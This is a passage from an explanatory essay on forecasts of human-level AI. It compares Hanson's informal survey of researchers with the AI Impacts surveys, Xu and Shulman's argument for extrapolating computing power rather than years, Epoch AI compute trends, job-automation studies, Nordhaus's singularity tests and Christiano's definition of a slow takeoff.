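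Up to 2014, one in five answers was "faster", compared with three of the four answers from 2015 on. All three of those people said the change had come within the previous five years, which puts its start around 2011 to 2013, about when deep learning took off.

Even moderate acceleration greatly shortens the time to human level. Suppose a subfield covered 5% of the distance in the past twenty years, and each twenty-year period brings twice as much progress as the one before. The next three periods add 10%, 20% and 40%, bringing the total to 75%. The following period would add 80%, so the last 25% takes about six years. The subfield reaches human level in about 66 years, instead of 380 at a constant pace.

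Grace suggested that some researchers may think of steady exponential growth as a constant pace and so report no acceleration. If Mitchell and Shanahan meant that, their answers are compatible with much earlier dates. But if the second decade had brought far more progress than the first, it would be odd to say that progress hadn't noticeably sped up, so it seems more likely that most of the researchers literally meant a steady pace.

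How far to project a recent speed-up is a harder question. Hanson had seen earlier bursts of enthusiasm fade, and a forecaster who had projected the pace of any of them would have been badly wrong. In that case a twenty-year average is the safer guide. If the speed-up lasts, the average includes many slow years that no longer say much about the future. (A separate objection is that the forecast should extrapolate computing power instead of years.)

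### The 2016 survey

In 2016 AI Impacts put Hanson's question to a much larger group, as part of a survey of everyone who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that 352 people replied, 21% of those contacted. Respondents saw different subsets of the questions, and 111 answered Hanson's.

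The wording was more careful than Hanson's. According to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), each person named the research area they had worked in longest and for how many years. They then considered three levels of progress:

- A, where the area was when they started working in it
- B, where it was now
- C, where it would need to be for software to have roughly human-level abilities at the tasks the area studies

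The researchers estimated what fraction of the distance from A to C their area had covered so far, and said whether progress had been faster in the first or second half of their time there. Comparing the two halves makes steady exponential growth harder to overlook.

The main difference is that people answered for however long they had worked in the area, usually far less than twenty years, with a median of six. As with Hanson's sample, Bergal divided each person's years by the fraction of the distance to human level covered in that time. She then subtracted the years already worked, and four more so that the estimate counted from 2020. For example, an answer of 13% in six years gives 6/0.13 − 6 − 4, or about 36 years. She left out four people who said their area had already reached human level.

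| Respondents | Number | Median years left from 2020 | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in the 2016 calculation | 107 | 36 | 2056 |
| Under 10 years in the area | 69 | 24 | 2044 |
| 10 years or more | 38 | 86 | 2106 |
| 20 years or more | 8 | 142 | 2162 |
| Hanson's informal survey | About 15 | 372 | 2392 |

The veterans Hanson asked gave answers that implied human-level AI was centuries away, but when AI Impacts put his question to a broader group, the median implied wait was only 36 years. In the same survey, 67% of respondents thought progress had been faster in the second half of their time in their area, and only 10% thought it had been faster in the first half.

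People who named a broad area such as machine learning gave answers that implied 32 years, compared with 44 for those who named something narrow such as robotics. This is the wrong way round. Machine learning as a whole should take at least as long as any of its parts, if reaching human level in the whole means reaching it in each part. The difference may come from how people think about large and small subjects. (The two groups, as AI Impacts counts them, also add up to 139 people, more than the 107 in the calculation.)

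### Why veterans' answers imply later dates

Hanson suggested the breakdown by experience in February 2020, when he wrote to AI Impacts that he had asked only people with at least twenty years in a field and proposed applying the same limit to the 2016 answers. Doing so raised the result, as he expected, from 36 years to 142, but left only eight people.

Newcomers and veterans could both describe the same progress correctly and still imply different timelines. Suppose an area covers 10% of the distance in fifteen years and another 10% in the next five. A veteran of all twenty years has seen an average of one percentage point a year, which implies another 80 years for the remaining 80 points. A colleague who arrived five years ago has seen two points a year, which implies 40. The estimates differ only because the veteran's average includes the slow years.

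AI Impacts offered this as one explanation, and it fits with most people reporting acceleration. Another is that newcomers overrate what has happened since they arrived. A third is that new researchers crowd into the fastest-moving areas, so veterans and newcomers are describing different areas. The newcomers' dates for human-level AI are better if the groups differ only because of averaging and the faster pace lasts, but the veterans' dates are better if newcomers are easily impressed, as Hanson was in 1983.

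Experience explains only part of the gap between the surveys. The eight veterans' figure of 142 years is still much less than Hanson's 372. His sample included researchers in reasoning by analogy and knowledge representation, fields nobody named in 2016, and AI Impacts cautioned that surveying only machine-learning researchers might leave out areas that human-level AI needs. The groups were also small, with eight people in one and about fifteen in the other, so chance could explain much of the difference.

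### The gap with directly stated dates

Researchers who gave a date directly mostly chose one within a few decades. In 2012 and 2013, while Hanson was collecting his first answers, the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Vincent Müller surveyed several groups, including the hundred most-cited living AI researchers. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Bostrom and Müller, 2025) reproduces the invitation, in which they asked people to reply even if they thought the exercise "futile or misguided". According to Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote the 2016 review of timelines for what is now Coefficient Giving, the most-cited group's median date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence was 2050, and the mean was 2072.

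That is more than three centuries before 2392. Part of the difference is in the definitions, since Bostrom and Müller asked about machines that could do most human professions as well as a typical person, which is easier than reaching human level at everything. But this seems unlikely to explain a gap of three centuries.

In her 2015 post, Grace listed nine possible explanations, several of which concern who Hanson had asked and how. Another, more favourable to Hanson, is that a question about dates invites the overoptimistic inside view, while a question about past progress invites the outside view. Muehlhauser similarly suspected that people who see no clear path to a technology will say it is ten to fifty years away whenever they are asked, because ten years may feel like the earliest reasonable guess and more than fifty may feel overconfident. Consistent with this, he noticed that the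 median forecast had moved later by about a year per calendar year.

Grace's other explanations support the dates researchers gave when asked directly. Researchers might have good reasons to expect acceleration that hadn't shown up yet, or might expect a few fast subfields to produce human-level AI even if the others lagged. She also allowed that either question might be so hard that its answers were meaningless.

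In the 2016 survey, people from the same pool answered both questions, so the results can show whether the form of the question caused the gap. When asked directly, the median respondent gave 2056 as the year with a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence. Extrapolating from the answers about past progress also gave 2056. Asking about past progress therefore doesn't by itself produce much later dates, and the gap in Hanson's survey must have come largely from whom he asked.

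The exact match is partly luck, because the direct answers depended heavily on the question's wording and the extrapolation agrees with only one version. When AI Impacts asked for the probability within 40 years, the median was 30% instead of 50%. When it asked about several specific jobs before asking about all occupations, the median date for a 50% chance was 90 years away.

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues found that seniority, measured in years since starting a PhD, didn't predict the dates researchers gave when asked directly for human-level AI. So researchers with long careers seem to have described slower progress than their juniors but expected human-level AI at about the same time. Perhaps they expected the recent speed-up to continue. Or they may have given a conventional date without checking it against their own experience, as Hanson would suspect.

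### The 2022 and 2023 rounds

AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023 with nearly the same questions. The *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* had 738 respondents from the same two conferences, and the *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* had 2,778 from six publication venues. The first published paper on the 2023 survey, by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), covered the answers about acceleration but did not extrapolate from the fractional-progress answers. The journal version added that extrapolation in October 2025.

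| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said progress was faster in the second half | 67% | 56% | 60% |
| Said progress was faster in the first half | 10% | 18% | 17% |
| Median wait from extrapolating progress | 40 years | Not reported separately | 19 years |
| Wait for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, all direct answers combined | 45 years | 37 years | 24 years |

AI Impacts gives 36 years for 2016, counting from 2020, which is 40 years counting from the survey. The last row has 45 years for 2016 instead of 40 because it combines both ways of asking directly for a date.

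Nineteen years from 2023 is 2042, fourteen years earlier than the date from the 2016 answers. Grace and colleagues think 19 years is an overestimate, because it assumes a constant pace and most respondents had seen acceleration. They also describe dividing each person's years by the fraction covered, but don't mention subtracting the years already worked. If they didn't subtract them, the time left would be even shorter. The same respondents, however, put full automation of all occupations 93 years away, so someone who relies on that question can still get a late date from the 2023 answers.

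Most of the people in these rounds had worked in their area for less than the twenty years Hanson required, and the median in 2023 was five years. Time in the field again had no significant effect on the dates they gave directly. The article doesn't split the extrapolated dates by experience, so it doesn't show whether veterans in 2023 still described progress as slowly as the eight in 2016 had. By January 2026, AI Impacts' blog listed a reanalysis of the 2023 survey and a guide to its methods, but no newer round. The anonymised answers are public, so anyone could apply Hanson's limit to them.

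## Whether to extrapolate years or computing power

The survey calculations assume that each future year will bring as much progress as an average past year. But the computing power available for AI grew roughly a thousandfold between 1992 and 2012, the two decades that Hanson's first respondents were judging. If that growth drove much of the progress, a forecaster should first estimate how much more computing power human-level AI needs, and then how long people will take to build that much.

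In July 2021 Mark Xu published the strongest technical objection of this kind to Hanson's method. He based it on interviews with Carl Shulman, who had argued with Hanson about ems (brain emulations) as a guest blogger in 2008. They sent Hanson a draft but got no response.

### A tenth of the way to ten billion dollars

Xu and Shulman begin with savings of $1 that grow by 10% a year. The number of years needed to reach X dollars is

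ln X / ln 1.1

This gives about 217 years to reach $1 billion and about 241 to reach $10 billion, so the last $9 billion take only 24 years. A saver who reached $1 billion and assumed that a tenth of the money meant a tenth of the time would expect to need over 2,170 years in total, about nine times too many.

She would do better to count tenfold increases. Getting from $1 to $10 billion takes ten of them, so she is a tenth of the way when she has $10, after 24 years. She would then estimate 240 years in total, which is about right. This is a logarithmic measure of progress, whereas counting dollars is a linear one.

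When researchers say their subfield has covered 5% of the distance to human ability, nobody knows what scale they have in mind. If each percentage point is a fixed amount, like a dollar, then scaling up the years taken so far is badly wrong, and the rest could go quickly. If each point is a fixed multiple, like a tenfold increase, scaling up the years is reasonable, but only while whatever drives progress keeps multiplying at its old rate. Xu and Shulman worked out what that would mean for computing power.

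### What 372 more years would require

One projection extends two trends over the 372-year wait implied by Hanson's survey. In it, the world economy grows by 3.5% a year, spending on the largest AI training run grows with it, and the price of computing falls tenfold every 7.7 years.

- Growth in spending: 1.035^372, or somewhat over 10^5
- Growth in computing per dollar: 10^(372/7.7), or about 10^48
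- Growth in computing for one training run: about 10^53

GPT-3, the OpenAI language model they took as the state of the art, needed about 10^23 operations to train. Multiplying by 10^53 gives about 10^76 operations for a single training run in the 2390s, or closer to 10^77 without the rounding. They knew the price trend would exceed physical limits long before then. They also left out any rise in the share of the economy spent on AI, which would have made the total larger.

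A rough estimate of the computing done by all nervous systems during evolution, from the first animals with neurons to humans, is 10^41 operations (10^25 a second for 10^16 seconds). The training run would be 10^35 times larger. Because evolution produced human intelligence without a designer, Xu and Shulman concluded that human-level AI must need far fewer than 10^76 operations.

The evolution estimate counts only neurons, but repeating evolution on a computer would also require simulating bodies and surroundings. A physical limit on computing allows a comparison without that problem. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10^−21 joules. All the sunlight that has reached the Earth in 4.5 billion years carried about 2.5 × 10^34 joules, enough for about 10^55 erasures. The projected training run would need at least 10^21 times as much energy, unless engineers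 learned to build reversible computers, which avoid erasing information.

Evolution might also have produced human intelligence only through extreme luck. People can exist only on planets where such intelligence evolved, so its appearance on Earth may hide how hard it was to evolve. Xu and Shulman thought this effect couldn't hide much extra difficulty, partly because similar abilities have evolved several times in separate lineages.

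Xu and Shulman concluded that the last few tenfold increases in computing power must seem to researchers to bring far more progress than the earlier ones. They gave the example of chimpanzees, which appeared after more than 99% of evolutionary history and more than 90% of the growth in brain size had already happened. But a researcher shown an AI with a chimpanzee's abilities would probably say it was much less than 90% of the way to a human. Hanson had answered a similar argument in 2008 by crediting culture with much of the human lead. That explanation doesn't weaken Xu and Shulman's argument much, because it still has a small change in brains preceding a huge change in abilities.

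### When computing power is not the bottleneck

The calculation matters only if computing power limits progress. Even with unlimited computers, researchers might not know how to build human-level AI and might need centuries to find out. In that case, 10^76 is the computing power they would have available by the time they worked it out, and they might use almost none of it.

Some recent evidence supports part of this reply. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, learned from more data than any earlier model but didn't seem markedly better than smaller rivals. Some people suspected that Grok 4 lacked the rivals' improved algorithms. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that were about equally good at predicting unseen data after their initial training. GPT-4o had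 a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

But finding better methods also takes computing power. According to Transformer, the big AI companies spend heavily on experiments to find out which training methods work before starting a long training run. A shortage of ideas may therefore be partly due to a shortage of computers to test them on.

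Hanson had suggested much the same thing in a post on Overcoming Bias. He asked why algorithms seemed to improve about as fast as computer hardware, even though large companies make hardware and many small groups of programmers make algorithms. On one production-planning task, computers had become 43 million times faster over 15 years, with processors contributing a factor of 1,000 and algorithms a factor of 43,000. He thought the most plausible explanation was that there are always plenty of ideas for better algorithms, and better hardware lets people try more of them. He predicted that algorithms would improve more slowly once hardware did.

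This makes it harder for Hanson to reply that computing power isn't the bottleneck. He also expected hardware progress to slow when power use forced engineers toward reversible computing. If algorithms then slow too, AI can't keep up its past rate of progress for two to four centuries, and it should arrive later than he estimated. Hanson (2015) accepted a mild version of this in *How To Survive a Robot Uprising*, writing that hardware gains had already been slowing and would probably slow software as well.

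### Other replies

Another reply is that Hanson's respondents were a small group and other surveys imply much shorter waits. Xu and Shulman acknowledged this and repeated the calculation for the veterans in the 2016 survey, whose answers implied a wait of 142 years. They got 10^43 operations, about a hundred times the estimate for evolution. They called this "more arguable but still extremely high", since engineers, unlike evolution, can aim at a goal.

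The answers from everyone in the 2016 survey implied 36 years. Over that period, the same two trends give only about 10^28 operations, which is no reason to reject the date. But most of those people had worked in their areas for only a few years, during which AI developers were already increasing their computing much faster. Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010. Thirty-six years of that growth would lead to 10^46 operations, which is also absurd. Xu and Shulman similarly argued that nobody could keep multiplying the computing in the largest models by ten every year for thirty years. Their objection therefore applies to the short survey dates as well as the long ones. In both cases they expected progress to speed up as AI approached human level.

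Hanson might also accept the enormous numbers. He has measured the distance to designed AI in doublings of the economy instead of years, and in *Researcher Returns Diminish* on Overcoming Bias, he described those doublings as logarithmic steps on a ladder of innovation. Xu and Shulman read this as a sign that he did mean growth in inputs. If so, he avoids the saver's mistake of counting dollars, but physical limits become a more immediate problem. In his example, an em economy fits 150 years of innovation into ten months. If hardware kept pace with everything else, as his method broadly assumes, computing per dollar would have to rise more than 10^19-fold in those ten months.

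Hanson's best reason for expecting steady progress from exponential growth in computing is the history of job automation. In the 2015 article, he observed that computer prices had fallen dramatically for seventy years while machines displaced workers at a fairly steady rate. He inferred that jobs differ greatly in how much computing power automating them requires, and that they are spread fairly evenly across that range. Each tenfold fall in price would then automate about as many jobs as the last, and no large cluster of jobs would be about to be automated.

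Econlib (2011) had already summed up this view as exponential computers with linear economic effects, and replied that the bottom of a long S-curve looks straight for a while. Seventy years of steady displacement fits both a straight line and the start of an S-curve if machines had automated only a small part of all work by the end of that period. Even if Hanson is right about the spread of jobs, the rate of automation should rise when computing power grows faster, and computing power has grown much faster since 2020.

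### Training compute since 2020

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, makes it possible to compare Xu and Shulman's assumptions with what happened.

| | Assumed growth per year | Measured growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest training runs | 3.5% | 3.5-fold |
| Computing per dollar | 35% | 49% (AI chips since 2023) |
| Training compute | 1.4-fold | 5-fold (since 2020) |

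Almost all of the difference comes from spending, which they had deliberately left out. AI chips have also improved slightly faster than they assumed, though in bursts, so the hardware slowdown that Hanson expected hasn't appeared in those chips. Training compute for the largest language models has risen about 10,000-fold since 2020, which would have taken about 28 years at 1.4-fold a year.

Under Hanson's typical answer of 5% in twenty years, AI should have covered another 1.5% of the distance in the six years since 2020 if progress depends on time, but about 7% if it depends on computing power. A reader who thinks AI has covered much more than 7% since GPT-3 must believe either that the original 5% was too low or that later increases in computing power bring more progress than earlier ones, as Xu and Shulman thought.

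The surveys also give some support to the same view. Between 2016 and 2023, the wait for human-level AI implied by researchers' reports of progress fell by an average of three years for each year that passed, although the later survey covered a wider range of conferences, which may explain some of the drop.

The evidence from measured ability is more mixed. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index, and the best score has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. These models work through a problem in steps before answering. A logarithmic measure would rise in a straight line if computing grew exponentially. But models without this kind of reasoning gained only six points a year, so progress per tenfold increase in computing isn't fixed. The index also has no mark for human level, so it can't show what share of the distance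 to that level either kind of model has covered.

Public figures for individual training runs have become scarce as companies disclose less. Epoch AI lists Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, as the largest known run. The companies' total computing power is easier to track. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's rose about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. These totals include computing used to serve customers, so they overstate what goes into building new models.

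### What happens if the growth slows

Spending can't keep growing this fast unless the economy does too. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Josh You explains that OpenAI and Anthropic have grown partly by taking a larger share of the world's AI chips. They probably had 15–20% at the end of 2025. If they start from 20% and keep growing a third faster than the world total each year, they will have about 80% within five years, and after that they can grow only about as fast as chip production.

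World investment in AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. You estimates that companies would have to more than double that investment every year to keep computing power growing fourfold a year. Even doubling it every year would raise it from 1% to 100% of today's world output in under seven years. He doesn't expect progress to halt suddenly, because existing budgets would keep buying more and better chips.

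Epoch AI identifies the length of training runs as another limit. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and that growth could slow after 2027 if developers stop lengthening them. Developers could compensate by using more chips at once.

A slowdown in the growth of computing power would lengthen a forecast based on computing power but not one based on years. Suppose a researcher who entered the field in 2020 thinks it has covered 30% of the distance to human level in her six years there. If she extrapolates years, she expects it to take another 14 (6/0.3 − 6). Training compute grew tenfold four times in those six years, so if each tenfold increase brings the same progress, the remaining 70% needs about nine more. At fivefold growth a year, those would take about 13 years, close to the first estimate. If spending levels off and computing power grows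 only through cheaper chips, at 49% a year, they would take about 54.

Her calendar estimate would then be about forty years too early. The problem would be smaller for Hanson's veterans, because 49% a year is close to the growth they had experienced. Their average pace might again be a fair guide, but the forecast would have to start from the point AI had reached when spending levelled off.

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, two of the forecasters with dates about thirty years away, reason from computing power. In *AGI is still 30 years away*, Erdil told Patel that he rejected extrapolating the share of the economy that AI has automated. He attributed that method to Hanson and said it would give a timeline of centuries. Besiroglu counted large new abilities, such as playing complex games or using language well, and found about one for every three tenfold increases in training compute. He thought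 only three or four more such increases were possible before data centres and chip factories took a substantial share of world output. That leaves room for about one more large ability while compute keeps growing this fast, and he thought AI might still lack several, including the ability to pursue a goal over a long period.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates the delay that a milder slowdown would cause, using OpenAI's projections of its spending on computing up to 2030. It forecasts that AI would complete tasks that take a person a month, with a 50% success rate, in 2033 instead of 2029. The delay is greater for longer tasks and higher standards of reliability.

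Forecasters who think AI needs little more computing power expect much shorter delays. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose limiting the share of computing power that companies devote to making AI more capable. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by one year.

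## Early deep learning, job automation data and a split among gradualists, 2016 to 2021

By 2016 deep learning, which trains large neural networks on many examples, was making headlines, and many commentators expected it to automate a large share of jobs. Hanson thought the mood resembled earlier booms of interest and concern, and in his 2019 interview with AI Impacts he listed ones in the 1930s, the 1960s and 70s, and the 1990s.

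The economic historians Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth examined what economists feared from technology between the late 18th century and the early 20th, and concluded that today's anxieties are not new. That record is good evidence that people raise false alarms, but weaker evidence about a machine that can do every job, since none of the earlier machines could.

Hanson thought the false alarms were harmful. He told his interviewers that enthusiasts had been announcing the age of space colonies for fifty years, and that when the right time comes, people may have learned to ignore them. He feared the same would happen with AI.

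### Big pipes and small pipes

In *This AI boom will also bust* (2016), Hanson asked readers to imagine a new way of making pipes. If it made every pipe cheaper, the gains might rival everything people now spend on pipes. If it improved only the largest pipes, the demonstrations would be spectacular but the gains would be modest, because most of the value of pipes is in the small ones.

Hanson thought deep learning was a big-pipe technology, and that most of the value firms get from predicting things comes from simple methods and small datasets. He had tweeted a computer scientist's remark that most firms that think they want advanced AI "really just need linear regression on cleaned-up data". Linear regression, which fits a straight line to data, is one of the oldest tools in statistics. Almost all the people who had watched such projects from the inside agreed with the remark. Hanson thought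 managers were pushing fashionable methods onto small problems, where they cost more than they were worth.

He then compared this with a 2013 forecast by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford, who estimated that computers put about 47% of US employment at risk, perhaps within a decade or two. Hanson reasoned that a technology about to automate that much work would already be earning large new revenues across a wide range of uses, and that most attempts to apply it would succeed. But he was hearing that most attempts did worse than the old methods. Even if self-driving cars replaced most drivers within a few decades, that would be within the normal historical pace of automation. To clearly exceed that pace, ten more occupations of that size would have to be automated in the same period.

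The 47% estimate was shaky from the start. According to *Opening the Frey/Osborne Black Box* (2016), Frey, Osborne and a group of machine-learning experts first labelled 70 of 702 jobs as automatable or not by "eye balling" the job descriptions. The estimates for the rest depended on those labels.

Hanson's own evidence was mostly hearsay, though some came from people doing the work. One reader, who commented on the LessWrong copy of *This AI boom will also bust*, had spent a summer on neural networks and found that nearly all the effort went into getting good training data, and that with good data the old method worked just as well and ran faster. Another reader asked whether the boom would bust or whether more general methods that needed less data and supervision would replace the current ones.

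That question concerned the weak point in the pipe analogy. Hanson assumed that each firm would have to build its own predictor from its own data, so small users would gain little. If one company can train a general system once and rent it to everyone, small firms can benefit without much data or their own experts.

### Twenty years of job ratings

In *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis* (2019), Keller Scholl, a graduate student, and Hanson looked for the features of a job that best predicted how automated it was. They used O*NET, a US Department of Labor database of occupations, for which experts had rated each job's automation on a scale from one to five at various times between 1999 and 2019. Scholl and Hanson collected 1,505 of these ratings, covering 832 jobs, along with data on 251 other features of the jobs.

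Pay, employment and two published measures of vulnerability to automation together explained about 15% of the variation in how automated jobs were. The best 25 O*NET features explained about 55%, and the other predictors added little once those were included. Two of the predictors could have been guessed in 1950: whether the speed of equipment sets the pace of the work, which was the strongest single predictor, and how important it is to repeat the same tasks.

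They also looked for changes over the twenty years:

- The features that best predicted automation stayed the same.
- The average reported level of automation did not change significantly.
- Jobs came to have more of the features that go with automation, enough to raise their expected level by about a third of a standard deviation.
- Jobs that became more automated did not, on average, change in pay or employment. Of six statistical terms that could have shown an effect, one was significant, and it pointed to employment rising.

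The second and third findings are hard to reconcile. If jobs had become more suitable for automation, the ratings should have gone up. One explanation is that the experts' standards rose, so an office that seemed highly automated in 1999 would have seemed ordinary in 2019. In *Automation*, the blog post announcing the study, Hanson acknowledged that this could have happened and that, if so, automation might have increased greatly without appearing in the data.

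The ratings are also sparse. There were 1,505 reports on 832 jobs over twenty years, so on average each job was rated roughly once every eleven years. A change that began in 2016 would appear in only a small part of the data.

Aaronson and Phelan (2020), however, found in *The Evolution of Technological Substitution in Low-Wage Labor Markets* that automation of low-wage work had sped up since the financial crisis and had reduced employment in routine jobs, both mental and manual. This automation was also accompanied by more demand for jobs that involve dealing with people. These findings needn't contradict Scholl and Hanson, who averaged over all jobs and all kinds of automation. In *No Recent Automation Revolution*, his post on the version of their paper published in *Economics Letters*, Hanson allowed that narrow categories, such as jobs that use robots, might show effects.

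So the study is decent evidence against the claim that an automation revolution was already well under way by 2019, but much weaker evidence about what would come next. Hanson thought it was relevant because most revolutions grow out of earlier trends, which a broad survey of jobs should pick up. But most automation in the data had nothing to do with AI, as he said in the interview, so AI could have improved a lot before it affected the average. In May 2025 he added a note to the post saying Scholl had told him that five more years of data didn't change the results much.

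The abstract of the 2019 paper draws a stronger conclusion than the data support. It suggests that workers have little to fear even if a revolution does come, because past automation didn't affect pay or employment. But past automation usually took over only some of a job's tasks and left people with the rest.

### Nordhaus's six tests

William Nordhaus, a Nobel laureate in economics, saw why that difference matters. If an airline reduces the pilots in each cockpit from two to one, output per pilot doubles. If it goes from one to zero, output per pilot becomes infinite. He still thought economists could look for early signs of such a change, and *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2021) set out six tests. He defined a singularity as economic growth passing 20% a year.

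Nordhaus's model has two inputs, labour and "information capital", which includes computers and software. Labour grows slowly or not at all, while information capital improves quickly. The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms can replace one input with the other. If it is below one, labour limits the economy and growth tends towards labour's pace. If it is above one, information capital takes a growing share of income, and since the economy can produce more of that capital, growth keeps accelerating. In one simulation he held labour constant, made capital 10% more productive each year and set the elasticity at 1.25. Growth looked fairly ordinary for decades and became extremely fast after about 70 years.

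| Test | What a coming singularity should look like | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution of capital for labour | Elasticity above one | Close to one | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth | Rising | Peaked in the 1950s, about 1% a year from 2000 to 2014 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income | Rising towards 100% | Up almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
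| Capital compared with output | Rising ever faster | Slowly falling since 1960, lately almost flat | Negative |
| Information capital as a share of all capital | Rising towards 100% | Rising, although the share of computers has lately fallen | Positive |
| Productivity gains that statistics miss | Faster growth in industries that use information technology | No sign through 2014 | Negative |

Two of the six were positive, and Nordhaus called those two only weakly so. He also estimated how far off they put the singularity. In his simulation, growth passes 20% a year when capital receives about 80% of income. Capital's share was about 40% and rising by 0.47 points a year, so the other 40 points would take

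40 / 0.47 ≈ 85 years

or until about 2100, give or take twenty years. The test based on information capital gave more than a century.

Nordhaus (2015) had already concluded in the working-paper version that the singularity was not near, and most of his data stop around 2014. A forum post that summarised the published article, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, asked whether his tests were good tests of forecasts about AI. They seem to be good tests of whether information technology had begun to transform the economy. But the elasticity came from decades when jobs such as flying a plane still needed a person. Nordhaus saw no reason for it to stay constant, and if AI learned to do whole jobs, it could rise well above one, which would make the straight-line projection to 2100 far too slow.

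### What would change Hanson's mind

In 2019, interviewers asked Hanson what evidence would change his views. Some of his answers concerned lumpiness. He wanted experiments on architecture, and he wanted researchers to score each AI advance by importance so that people could check whether recent ones were unusually large. He said these conversations usually came down to the question "Is this time different?"

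The job ratings could also show a departure from trend, if the features that predict automation started to change or if automation started to affect wages and employment. He hoped someone would find a way to separate AI from other machinery. This approach would track AI's actual effects on business and help people decide when to prepare for upheaval in the labour market, but he acknowledged that it would not detect what he called "extreme tail possibilities".

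He said that finding a major difference in architecture between human and chimpanzee brains, such as extra structure that lets people do more with abstract ideas, could also change his view. He was harder to persuade that the brain is simple. In most programs, he pointed out, a few lines of code take up most of the running time. A brain does its work in parallel, so the equivalent of those few lines would fill most of its volume. Scientists might therefore understand 90% of the brain's volume as one simple structure and still be missing nearly everything else that makes it work.

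Finally, he said that his projection from veteran researchers' experience would hold only while AI stayed in "a similar regime" of problems, tools, people and incentives. That is a large concession, because the boom was already changing several of those. He didn't say how anyone would recognise a new regime, but he suggested that experts list, for each problem, which difficulties AI could and couldn't handle, so they would know when it was getting close.

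### Slow takeoff without a late date

In April 2016, staff at Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, asked Hanson about the reasons to doubt a "hard takeoff", roughly what Yudkowsky meant by foom. *A conversation with Professor Robin Hanson* (2016) records his answers. Within a few years, the best-known defender of gradual AI was Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who thought of AI timelines in decades rather than centuries.

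*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* attributes the change partly to ems (brain emulations), which Hanson had expected to come first. Machine learning had since progressed much faster. Christiano's 2018 post *Takeoff Speeds* took up some of Hanson's arguments without the ems. He disagreed with many of Hanson's more detailed claims, and didn't think the case for gradual progress depended on intelligence being messy and made of many parts. His main argument was simply that before anyone can build an extremely powerful AI, someone will be able to build a slightly worse one, which will already be very useful.

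He also defined slow takeoff in a way that people could check, as world output doubling over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. That means four years of growth averaging about 19% a year before any year of 100% growth. Both rates are far above today's 3% or 4%.

Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for AI Impacts, looked for past cases in which output had doubled without first doubling over a period four times as long. Kokotajlo noted that output doubled in the 300 years after 1300 but had not doubled in the 1,200 years before. This case doesn't strictly qualify, because output had doubled in the 1,200 years ending in 1200. It is also a poor comparison for a new technology, because output had fallen between 1100 and 1300.

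The definition specifies the order of two events but not their dates. If output first doubles in a single year in 2040 or 2140, the takeoff was slow as long as an earlier four-year doubling had finished by then. The definition does rule out some very early dates for a slow takeoff, because an economy still growing at 3% can't complete a four-year doubling and then a one-year doubling within the next two or three years.

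Christiano's reading of history also pointed to earlier dates than Hanson's reading of it as a series of long eras of steady growth. Both relied on De Long's estimates of world output. In *Hyperbolic growth*, Christiano listed how long each doubling had taken since the year 0: about 1,000 years, then 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15. On this reading, growth has been speeding up for most of two thousand years and needs no new era to speed up further. But the pattern broke after 1975, when the next doubling took 20 years and the one after that took even longer. If the pattern resumed, with each doubling taking half as long as the last, doublings of 10, 5, 2.5 and 1.25 years would follow. These would take about 19 years in total and meet Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff.

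### How fast a slow takeoff can be

A comment under *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, apparently by Christiano, gives a simple example in which AI can replace people completely, so total output is the sum of human and AI output. AI output triples every year, while human output stays at 1 in the table.

| Year | AI output | Total output | AI's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1.01 | 1% |
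| 2 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 4% |
| 3 | 0.11 | 1.11 | 10% |
| 4 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 25% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 6 | 3 | 4 | 75% |

Output first doubles in a single year between years 5 and 6. It grew by 98% over the four years before that, and any ordinary growth in human output would push that past a doubling. So AI output tripling every year is about the fastest growth that still counts as slow in this model. Even so, AI goes from 4% of the economy to 75% in four years. Someone following Hanson's advice to watch AI's share of income would have had little time to react.

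Hanson was the most famous gradualist of 2008, but his own forecast would probably count as a fast takeoff under the 2018 definition. An economy that doubles every three months grows sixteenfold in a year. If a sector growing at that rate were simply added to the old economy, total output would double within a year, with hardly any warning in the four years before. This might not hold if the new sector grew slowly at first, or if it blended with the old one as industry did in his model.

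Tom Davidson later modelled the same period in more detail. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* reports that he estimated AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them. AI well beyond human level would follow within another year. The review compares this to skiing down Mount Everest, where the slope is continuous.

### Christiano against Yudkowsky

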